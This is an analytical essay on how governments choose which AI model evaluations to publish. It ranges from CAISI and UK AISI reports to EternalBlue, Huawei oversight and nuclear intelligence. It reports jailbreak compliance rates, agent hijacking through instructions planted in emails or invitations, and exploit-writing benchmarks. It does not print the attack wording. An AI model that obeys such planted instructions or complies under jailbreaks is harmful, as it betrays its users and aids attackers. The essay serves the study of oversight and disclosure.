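# How governments publicize hazards in rival countries' AI models and withhold findings about their own

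## Who tests AI models for governments, and what publication changes

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices that test whether AI models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether their safeguards fail when a user asks for something harmful. Officials then choose which results to publish. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the tests. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with American developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The full reports it had published on named models by then covered Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

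American models do appear in those reports, as baselines for evaluating the Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It shows how OpenAI's GPT-5 scored next to DeepSeek's models, but includes very little about what CAISI finds when an American model is the focus of an evaluation.

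Selective publication is when a government publishes findings about some models and withholds comparable findings about others, in this case depending on the developer's country. Part of this practice is written policy. According to NIST's summary of President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but the duty to publish evaluations covers only frontier models from China. This difference is recent. Before June 2025, the same office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests it had run jointly with the British on models not yet released, as NIST's list of the office's publications shows.

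### The testing bodies and their access

CAISI works by agreement, and no law obliges a developer or another federal agency to act on its results, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Its budget is also small. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer, which also counted a federal loan, estimated CAISI's funding at about $15 million and the British body's at almost six times as much. By October 2026 the government had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

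The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested models since November 2023, including models from several countries. It also depends on developers' willingness to cooperate. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that it tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers and has tested more than 30. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of this testing as trends by domain, which gives the public less detail than a report on each model would, but more than no report.

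China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires security assessments of generative AI services that it considers able to sway public opinion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks on models. In a study covered in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do.

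How much these bodies can learn about a model depends heavily on how its developer distributes it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run, test and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders reach it only through the developer's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from a Beijing company, gives the clearest account of the difference in practice. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai. It queried the American models through cloud services, and for the capability tests it used versions with the "system-level safeguards" switched off. These safeguards are filters that the developer runs around a model, separate from the refusals trained into it. Ordinary customers get the versions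 with the filters on, so deep testing of a closed model needs the developer's consent.

Testing a downloaded copy of a model can miss problems in the developer's own service. CAISI tested its copy of GLM-5.2 without querying Z.ai's service, and warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. Chinese models are also not always available to download. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3's weights when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests, citing the model's hosting setup. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a few days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

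No state needs special permission to test a model that is on sale or open for download worldwide. A Chinese institute can download gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, just as CAISI downloads GLM-5.2. Any government can also buy an account for a closed model unless the seller turns it away. Because the account comes with the safeguards on, it is good enough for testing how well the model refuses harmful requests, but much less useful for learning what the model could do if it didn't refuse them.

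Developers do deny governments access to their models, or at least delay it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that UK AISI got no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. ITPro relied on Politico's unnamed sources for this and had no confirmation from either company, although Politico also quoted a senior US official who called it standing policy. If that is right, an ally's access to a closed American model now depends on the US government as well as the developer.

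### What a test can find

A capability finding is a result about what a model can do. One of CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 was ExploitBench, which gives a model a faulty version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, and earns points for each stage it reaches between crashing the program and running code of its choice. In CAISI's testing, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

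Safeguard findings concern how well a model refuses harmful requests or resists manipulation. Users jailbreak a model by wording a request so that it complies with something it is trained to refuse. In agent hijacking, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent abandons its user's task. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. It also reported that agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on frontier American models.

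A model's safeguards can work well on some requests and badly on others. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI applied a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, whose wording doesn't signal bad intent.

Safeguards also interfere with measuring capability, because a model scores zero on any task it refuses, even one it could do. CAISI therefore wants the outer filters off when it measures capability. Anyone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals entirely, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse it.

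CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking questions on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party promotes an official position. The model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, and its English answers with about 7%. These political findings are relevant to people who use the model for news, but they have no bearing on whether it can write an exploit.

NIST nonetheless put capability, safeguard and political findings on a single page in September 2025, along with prices and download counts, under a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". Combining the findings makes them harder to interpret, because a poorly guarded model is less dangerous if it is bad at hacking. A Chinese model's lag in capability is therefore reassuring even when its failure on safeguards is alarming, but Lutnick's statement treats both as a general "weakness".

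### Whom publication helps, and whom it may arm

If a user who lets an AI agent sort her email reads that strangers can hijack it through a calendar invitation, she can choose another agent or keep this one away from her bank messages. A town council buying a model to answer residents' questions can compare published refusal rates before it signs a contract. Private warnings would miss most of these buyers because officials do not know who they are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

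Defenders gain most from findings about what a model can do. In April 2026, UK ministers used UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos to warn company directors that cyber attacks would soon need less human skill (*Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026). A firm can respond to such a warning by updating its software sooner, without knowing how the model works. The UK publicized this hazard in an American model within about a week of the model's announcement.

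For the developer of the tested model, a private message is as useful as a public report, and probably more so, because it gives the developer time to fix the problem before it becomes public. A public report also informs other developers. Suppose a tester publicly reports that one company's chatbot gives away the ending of a detective novel, which it was instructed not to do, whenever the question is in rhyme. Every other company can immediately try rhymes on its own chatbot.

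Publication can also help people who want to misuse a model. If a tester publishes the exact wording that gets a model to write malicious software, others can use it. This is a stronger reason to withhold the method than to withhold how often it works. CAISI already treats the two differently, keeping its sets of harmful cyber and biology questions private while publishing percentages. But percentages can still help someone choose a model to misuse. Anyone looking for a hacking assistant could read in CAISI's report that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release and that it did not refuse to develop exploits.

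Fear of misuse does not explain the American pattern very well. OpenAI or Anthropic can repair a safeguard on its own servers, after which the published flaw is mostly useless to attackers. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so a published flaw in one stays usable for as long as people run it. A government worried about misuse would therefore disclose less about GLM-5.2 than about GPT-5.5. A reasonable reply is that anyone can probe a downloadable model, so a report on it tells attackers little that they could not find out themselves, whereas outsiders do not know the abilities of an unreleased closed model. This is a good reason to withhold capability findings on unreleased models. It is a much weaker reason to withhold safeguard findings on closed models already on sale, because the developer has had time to fix the fault.

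### Four kinds of silence

When a government publishes nothing about a model, the simplest explanation is that nobody tested it. CAISI has few people and little money, and UK AISI cannot run pre-release tests on a model it has not received.

The testers may have told only the developer. NIST says the agreements behind CAISI's tests are meant to bring about "voluntary product improvements", which don't require a public report. Developers sometimes publish these findings later in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable.

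A contract may forbid a government tester from publishing its results. This is plausible wherever a company hands over an unreleased product, but for CAISI it is conjecture. NIST's announcement of the agreements covers information-sharing and tests in classified settings but includes no rule on who may publish results. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements in August 2024, but CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, so even the original terms would not settle whether CAISI may publish now.

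Finally, the result may be classified. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified benchmarking process to measure models' cyber abilities. Readers can sometimes tell that classified material exists. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models, for example, lists a classified annex in its table of contents. An official can also order a tester to stay silent without relying on a contract or classification. The White House did this to CAISI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

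Outsiders cannot tell why a government has published no findings about a model unless someone inside discloses the reason. The two system cards that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities credit CAISI with none. CAISI may not have looked for any, may have found none, may have reported some that the developers left out, or may hold results that it is not allowed to release. The cards are consistent with all of these explanations. Governments may also decline to confirm that a test took place. When a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan (2026), in a further answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. But in September 2026 UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair by letter that the institute had tested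 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and that no organisation outside the United States had had access to Mythos 5.1.

A government can keep such findings about a closed American model secret only if the developer and any foreign institute that has tested the model stay quiet, and no public incident reveals the hazard. Even when every figure in a published report is correct, the choice of models, tests and comparisons can give a skewed impression. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the American frontier and showed the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this result with an independent index on which the gap had held roughly steady.

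## Before AI: why governments expose rivals' flaws and keep quiet about their own

If officials give some weight to their own country's interests each time they decide whether to publish a finding, their government's public record can become skewed even though none of them set out to mislead. Officials faced the same choice long before AI, over flaws in computer software, Chinese equipment in telephone networks, and secret nuclear weapons programs.

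### A rule for deciding what to publish

Suppose an official has a true finding about a product and weighs three things. B is the protection people gain from publication, because they can switch products or take precautions. H is the help that publication gives attackers. S is the effect on the official's own country, whether commercial (lost sales) or strategic (lost prestige or bargaining power). It is positive when the finding damages a rival country's product and negative when it damages a domestic one. The official publishes when

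B − H + S > 0.

Suppose a finding has B = 4 and H = 3, in arbitrary units. An official who doesn't care where the product comes from sets S at zero, gets a score of +1, and publishes. An official who does care might set S at +2 if a rival country's company made the product and −2 if a domestic company did. The same test result would then score 4 − 3 + 2 = +3 for the rival's product, and the official would publish it, but 4 − 3 − 2 = −1 for the domestic product, and the official would withhold it.

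With S at 2, the product's origin changes the decision only when B − H lies between −2 and +2:

| B − H | Score, rival's product | Score, domestic product | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +6 | +2 | Both findings |
| +1 | +3 | −1 | Only the rival's |
| −1 | +1 | −3 | Only the rival's |
| −4 | −2 | −6 | Neither finding |

A flaw that criminals are already exploiting and that users can fix with an update belongs in the top row, while working attack code for a flaw that nobody can fix yet belongs in the bottom row. An official can therefore cite an urgent public warning about a domestic product as proof of even-handedness while still favouring domestic firms in every close case. Britain's April 2026 warning about Anthropic's Mythos is weak evidence of how a government would treat a less urgent finding about one of its own companies.

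In the two middle rows, the official's decisions cause different kinds of harm. At +1, the official keeps quiet about the flaw in the domestic product, though people would be better off knowing about it. At −1, the official publishes the flaw in the rival's product even though publication helps attackers more than it protects users. Some of the users exposed may be the official's fellow citizens, since people buy foreign products.

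The larger S is, the more findings fall into the middle, where publication depends on a product's origin. If two countries barely compete in a technology, S might be 0.5, and origin would decide only the closest calls. If both governments think the technology will determine which of them is stronger, S might be 5, and origin would decide most cases. Testers could be equally careful in both situations, so an office's record of accurate measurement is weak evidence about how it chooses what to publish.

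S is hard to detect because real officials do not write these numbers down. An official who wants to withhold a finding can set H at 5 instead of 3 and describe the decision as caution about attackers, without mentioning the domestic company. Outsiders cannot easily show that he is wrong.

S can also have an unexpected sign. A finding that a domestic model is the best in the world at writing exploits is both a warning and an advertisement, and a government that wants to show its industry is ahead may be glad to publish it. That government has no such reason to publish a finding that a simple jailbreak works on the same model. If the rule is roughly right, safeguard findings about domestic models should be the hardest to find in public, and capability scores for those models should appear mainly where they make the models look good.

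### When telling the developer is enough

An official who gives no weight to S can produce the same pattern. Suppose she finds a jailbreak in a domestic developer's closed model. She phones the company, which repairs the model on its own servers, so every customer gets the repair automatically. This provides most of the protection, B, without publication. A public report would add only perhaps 1 more, by helping customers who want to know whether the flaw affected them and other developers who might have the same problem. If H is still 3, the net value of publishing is 1 − 3 = −2, so she keeps quiet.

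If she finds the same jailbreak in an open-weight model from a company in Beijing, the company may not respond to her. Even if it does, it can't fix the copies already running on other people's machines. Publication is the only way to reach the owners of those machines, so B remains 4 and the score is +1. She publishes the flaw in the Chinese model and stays silent about the one in the American model, and S is zero in both cases.

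Under the two explanations, officials behave differently after a repair. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, H falls towards zero. The impartial official's score becomes 1 − 0 = +1, so she publishes late. The official who protects domestic firms gets 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, so she never publishes. Like the impartial official, security researchers commonly tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. Silence while a developer works on a repair is therefore consistent with good faith, but it is much harder to explain this way if it continues a year after the repair.

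They also differ on capability findings. Telling the developer privately works well for a jailbreak because the developer can fix it. If a model writes exploits because it is very good at programming, there is no comparable fault to fix, and the developer has probably already measured the ability. Telling the developer can still help before release, when the developer can delay the model or add stronger filters, but it does not warn others, such as hospitals, to update their software.

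The clearest test of whether officials are impartial or protecting domestic firms would use exceptions to the usual pattern of closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones. An impartial official cares whether a developer will listen and can get a fix to users. She would treat an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss much like a Chinese open-weight model, and she would first contact the developer of a closed Chinese service privately if that developer responds to messages. An official protecting domestic firms would publish findings about the Chinese service and withhold those about gpt-oss.

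Governments have another innocent reason for silence, which I suspect matters in practice: testers of closed models depend on the developer's consent. If a government embarrasses a company that let it test an unreleased model, the company may refuse next time, and the government would lose the chance to catch something worse. An official could reasonably treat that risk as a reason not to publish. But relying on this argument is awkward, because it gives the company being tested an informal veto over what the public learns.

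### What readers can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people who are sceptical of silence can force information out of someone who would rather withhold it. Their examples concern sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it, and who can stay silent but cannot lie. The same reasoning applies to a government that has tested a domestic model and wants the public to think the model is safe.

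Suppose the model's hazard can be anything from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely dangerous), with every value equally likely. If the government never publishes, readers assume the average, 0.5, so a government with a result below 0.5 does better by publishing. Once readers realize this, they take silence to mean a result between 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.75. Governments with results between 0.5 and 0.75 then do better by publishing too. Readers now take silence to mean a result above 0.75, which averages 0.875, and the process continues until only the worst possible result stays hidden.

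This depends on three strong assumptions: readers know that the government has a result, they notice that it hasn't published it, and publishing has no other downside. Even a small downside stops the process early. If publishing does the government 0.1 of harm on the same scale, for instance because it helps attackers, the government withholds results above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, publishing and silence are equally bad for the government, because publishing leaves readers believing 0.8 and adds 0.1 of harm, while silence leaves them believing 0.9, the average of everything from 0.8 to 1.

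Silence can also last because readers may not know whether there is anything to publish, as the accounting researcher Ronald Dye argued in 1985. A company's managers might have no news about its prospects, and a government might not have run a test. Readers then can't tell whether a silent company or government is withholding bad news or has nothing to report.

To see how much they can hide, keep the hazard between 0 and 1 and add a one-half chance that the government can report nothing, because it hasn't tested the model or because a contract forbids publication. Otherwise it knows the hazard and may publish or keep quiet. It will publish results below some cutoff t and withhold those above it. Readers who see silence must average over two possibilities:

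- With probability 1/2, the government had nothing it could report, and the hazard averages 1/2.
- With probability (1 − t)/2, the government is withholding a result above t, and the hazard averages (1 + t)/2.

Weighting each average by its probability gives the hazard that readers should expect after silence:

(2 − t²) / (2(2 − t)).

At the cutoff, the government does equally well by publishing t or keeping quiet, so this expression must equal t. Rearranging gives t² − 4t + 2 = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is t = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

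The government therefore withholds the worst 41% of the findings it could publish. Those findings have an average hazard of 0.79, but when a government publishes nothing, readers should estimate a hazard of only 0.59, because only about 29% of silent governments are concealing a bad result and the rest have nothing to report. As a result, a model with a hazard of 0.95 looks safer than it is, while a harmless model that nobody has tested looks slightly worse than it should.

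More generally, if q is the chance that the government has nothing it can report, it withholds results above a cutoff of 1/(1 + √q). The cutoff is about 0.91 when q is 1% and about 0.51 when q is 90%. When silence has an innocent cause more often, readers can infer less from it, so the government can withhold more bad news.

Blanket classification raises q. If an order makes every result in some category secret before anyone has seen it, and allows no exceptions, silence about a particular model carries no information. Readers should keep assuming the average, 0.5, for every model in the category. The order also removes bias from what the government publishes about the category, because it publishes nothing. And it relieves officials of pressure to publish, since nobody can reasonably ask why they withheld a result that the law forbids them to release.

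Most classification rules allow exceptions, because officials who can classify a result can usually declassify it too. If they release the reassuring results and keep the alarming ones secret, they are choosing what to publish, as in Dye's example. Outsiders may still assume that the order is the reason for every unpublished result, so classification can hide this choice. The classified benchmarking process of June 2026 concerns cyber abilities, so it is a poor explanation for a failure to publish how often jailbreaks work on a chatbot.

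For a rival's model, the government instead wants readers to believe the hazard is high. With the same one-half chance of having nothing to report, it therefore publishes results above about 0.41 and withholds lower ones. Even if the two countries' models were equally hazardous, the published findings would all be true but would average 0.29 for domestic models and 0.71 for the rival's.

All of this assumes that readers know what the government wants and think hard about what it hasn't published. Many people never notice that a report is missing. If everyone took silence to mean that a model was harmless, a government that cared only about its own model's reputation would publish nothing about that model.

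### EternalBlue and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American intelligence agencies often find flaws in software before its maker does. They can tell the maker, which can then protect all its users, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. The Obama administration established the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make this choice, but the public learned little about how it worked until the Trump administration released an unclassified charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the government's first public explanation of how it makes these decisions.

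The National Security Agency (NSA)'s decision to keep a Microsoft Windows flaw secret went badly wrong. The flaw was in the Windows file-sharing system, and the agency built an exploit for it, known as EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of the agency's tools, began leaking them in 2016, and published EternalBlue in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed the fix. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread between computers worldwide, locking files and demanding payment. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments.

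Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) connected the charter to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak, and the headline of Henderson (2017), *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*, connected it to the WannaCry ransomware. The charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw, so whoever wants secrecy must argue for it. American policy on publishing AI evaluations sets no such default for domestic models.

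EternalBlue fits the general rule that officials weigh protection against other interests, but not the explanation that they keep flaws secret to protect domestic firms. Windows is an American product, and the NSA kept the flaw secret because it wanted to use it, which didn't help Microsoft. This motive complicates the sign of S for rivals too. An agency that finds a flaw in Chinese network equipment may want to keep it secret because a public report would let the Chinese manufacturer repair it. A government exposes a rival's flaw when embarrassing the rival or protecting its own citizens is worth more to it than the chance to exploit the flaw.

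The rule also leaves out the chance of a leak. In the earlier example, publishing the domestic finding scored −1, so withholding looked slightly better. Suppose a leak would lower the score by 20. Withholding is then worse if the chance of a leak exceeds one in twenty. Officials may find that chance hard to estimate, and they have a reason to guess low when the secret is useful to them. If an AI model is on sale, its weaknesses are probably harder to keep secret than EternalBlue was, because every customer can look for them.

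WannaCry also shows that privately warning a developer can be insufficient. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but it protected only the computers whose owners installed it. The problem is worse for open-weight AI models, because someone who has downloaded one may never hear from its developer again.

### Britain's published reports on Huawei

Britain handled flaws in a Chinese company's products much more openly. Huawei supplied equipment to British telephone networks, and in November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency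 GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

The board also published good news. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covered 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance".

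The harshest verdict came in March 2019, when the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British network operators during 2018. It could not yet confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board called this a proposed budget for activities the company hadn't yet specified. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) judged the board's report the most detailed public account of security concerns about Huawei from any national government up to then.

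The board said it published so much detail because it needed to justify its reduced level of assurance and wanted to help operators without a seat on the board understand the risks in their networks. That is a good description of B. It kept H down by describing kinds of flaw, such as default passwords and memory errors, without explaining how to exploit specific ones.

Private warnings continued alongside publication. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), since 2012 the centre had sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details to give people in Britain time to assess the danger and respond. It did this once in 2019. This suggests a legitimate reason to treat a foreign vendor differently,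 since telling the vendor may expose the details to more people before users are safe.

Private warnings also produced disappointing results. In 2019 the board reported "no material progress" on the problems it had raised the year before, and in 2020 it reported only limited progress. During 2019, the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to contain them. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code completely. When a developer responds like this, an official cannot assume that telling the company has secured most of B.

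The reports are more convincing than a list of bad findings because they include conclusions that an opponent of Huawei would not have chosen. The 2019 and 2020 reports both stated that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board, including its Huawei members, unanimously agreed on both reports and decided each year that it needed no confidential annex, so the published text contained its full analysis.

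Readers also knew how much testing lay behind each report. The centre completed 27 product evaluations in 2017, 39 in 2018 and 42 in 2019, and aimed to examine every relevant Huawei product at least every two years. In Dye's terms, this made q very small. Readers also knew when a report was due, so a missing one would have attracted attention. When the 2020 report came out late, the board opened it by attributing the delay to the pandemic and to work on the effects of American sanctions.

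But these reports covered only Huawei. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement' in Huawei's overall security practices* reported that the company responded to the 2020 findings by calling for all vendors to face an equally robust benchmark. Huawei had an interest in saying so, but its point is fair. The reports show that Huawei's engineering was poor, but they don't show whether its European competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, did any better, which an operator choosing a supplier also needed to know.

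The case involved more than hostility to a rival. Britain had no large manufacturer of its own to promote against Huawei, and its operators had already installed a great deal of Huawei's equipment, so alarming findings could be expensive at home. But the United States was pressing its allies to distrust Huawei, and Skadden noted that the 2019 report strengthened the American case. S was probably mixed and fairly small. The case therefore shows how officials can report on a foreign product when they have less reason to slant their findings, but it can't show how Britain would have treated a comparable British company.

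### Intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs

Research on nuclear weapons provides the strongest evidence against explaining disclosure simply by who is a friend and who is a rival. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), political scientists Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to study 13 cases in which a state secretly pursued nuclear weapons after 1967 and the United States knew more than most other governments. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990) and shared it in the other eight.

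Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing a violation can cause more violations in two ways, which they call the threat mechanism and the pessimism mechanism. In the first, states that learn a neighbour is building a bomb may want one for their own defence. In the second, states may conclude that breaking the rules is common and carries little stigma. A government that wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should therefore stay quiet when it can't make the violator stop and expects other states to copy the violation. Otherwise, it should publicize what it knows.

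Their formal model assumes the government cannot lie, because it has to present evidence. As in the B − H + S rule, the government can still mislead others about how common a problem is just by choosing which true findings to release.

Israel is their clearest example of concealment. By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek their own weapons or Soviet protection, and that more distant states would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep the program hidden. The New York Times reported it within a year, but officials had expected leaks. They hoped continuing doubt might delay other countries'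 programs by five to ten years.

Brazil was no more likely to give in to American pressure, but Washington had less reason to hide the Brazilian nuclear program because it did not expect neighbouring countries to respond by building bombs. South Korea was an ally in a dangerous region, but it depended heavily on American money and military protection, so American officials expected pressure to work. They therefore told potential suppliers about its nuclear program and leaked the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended the program in December 1976.

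Carnegie and Carson doubted that the United States had simply protected its allies and exposed its adversaries. Washington concealed the programs of Iraq and India, which were not American allies, but publicized those of South Korea and Taiwan. Their theory correctly predicts all 13 cases, which is impressive, but they judged both the conditions and the outcomes themselves, often from the same documents. They also acknowledge that the secrecy about Pakistan could be explained by other reasons.

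Their definition of publicity matters even more for AI. It includes private briefings to other governments and authorized leaks, as well as public statements. Because South Korea was an ally, American officials avoided criticizing it openly and spread the information quietly. The alliance affected how the United States disclosed what it knew, even where it didn't prevent disclosure. If publicity meant only public reports issued in a government's name, South Korea would look like a case of protecting a friend.

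Some of this reasoning carries over to AI. If an American office announced that a domestic model could break into well-defended networks, China might speed up its own work, much as the threat mechanism predicts. If a report showed that every leading model could be jailbroken, developers might decide that weak safeguards were normal and spend less on improving them. Both would be reasons, unrelated to sales, to withhold findings. But no treaty forbids a country to build a model that writes exploits, so concealment has less of an agreed rule to protect. Concern about a race would also be a reason to withhold alarming findings about Chinese models, so it wouldn't justify silence about domestic ones alone.

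Carnegie and Carson's later paper, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), examines the opposite problem, in which governments want to reveal another state's violations but fear exposing their intelligence sources and methods. The draft of their book *Secrets in Global Governance* extends this to commercially sensitive information. An American tester that downloads a Chinese open-weight model has no secret source to protect, but its findings about a closed American model may contain the developer's trade secrets. For this reason too, an impartial government could publish more about the Chinese model. Protecting trade secrets is a stronger reason to remove them from a report than to withhold a refusal rate that any customer could measure.

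Concealment also does more harm once other states know it happens. In Carnegie and Carson's model, states that know violations can be hidden start to suspect violations that haven't occurred, and may arm themselves in response. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced, and it became apparent that Washington had concealed what it knew during the 1980s. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained stronger inspection powers in the years that followed. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that governments wanted this partly because they no longer trusted the United States to share what it found.

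## 2024 to September 2025: from joint tests of American models to the DeepSeek report

In November 2024, the American government published evidence that a leading American AI model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would help with most harmful requests if the user applied a known jailbreak. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, and its British counterpart had both tested the model. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release.

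Ten months later, the same American office published more alarming jailbreak results, this time for Chinese models, with American models as the baseline.

### Two joint tests in late 2024

Before Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested it and told the company what they found. Four weeks after the release, the institutes published a technical report on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

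Most of the capability findings were unremarkable. US AISI tested the model on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best reference model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, Sonnet scored well below human experts in most categories, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once the testers gave it software tools.

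The safeguard findings were much worse for Anthropic. UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unchanged jailbreak that it had written for the previous version. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and covered subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. The new Sonnet complied with 77.8% of them on the first try and with 97.8% at least once in five tries.

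Some jailbreaks get a model to comply but also make its answers worse, so a high compliance rate can exaggerate the danger. UK AISI checked for this by adding the jailbreak to difficult but harmless science questions. Sonnet's accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the institute tested Sonnet as an agent that could use several tools to carry out a harmful task, a simple template raised its compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

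To measure how useful the answers were, US AISI had another language model grade each one from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptional help), after calibrating the grader against 50 answers that people had graded. When US AISI asked for harmful help directly, 98% of Sonnet's answers scored 1. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

Other attacks were less successful. In an exploratory test with a different set of requests, UK AISI got Sonnet to comply with only 19% of them, even with 20 tries at each. A tester who had used only that attack would have published a much lower compliance rate for the same model, so the choice of attack also matters when interpreting CAISI's later figures for DeepSeek.

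*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a response from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the biology and safeguard results "significant shortcomings". The institutes used milder language, describing the jailbreak results as consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, and declined to judge whether Sonnet was safe to release.

They also identified the jailbreaks only by labels such as "Known Attack #1", without publishing the wording, and UK AISI withheld all of its biology findings. Still, this is close to what the impartial official described earlier would do, and it is an exception to the prediction that governments will keep quiet about weak safeguards in domestic models.

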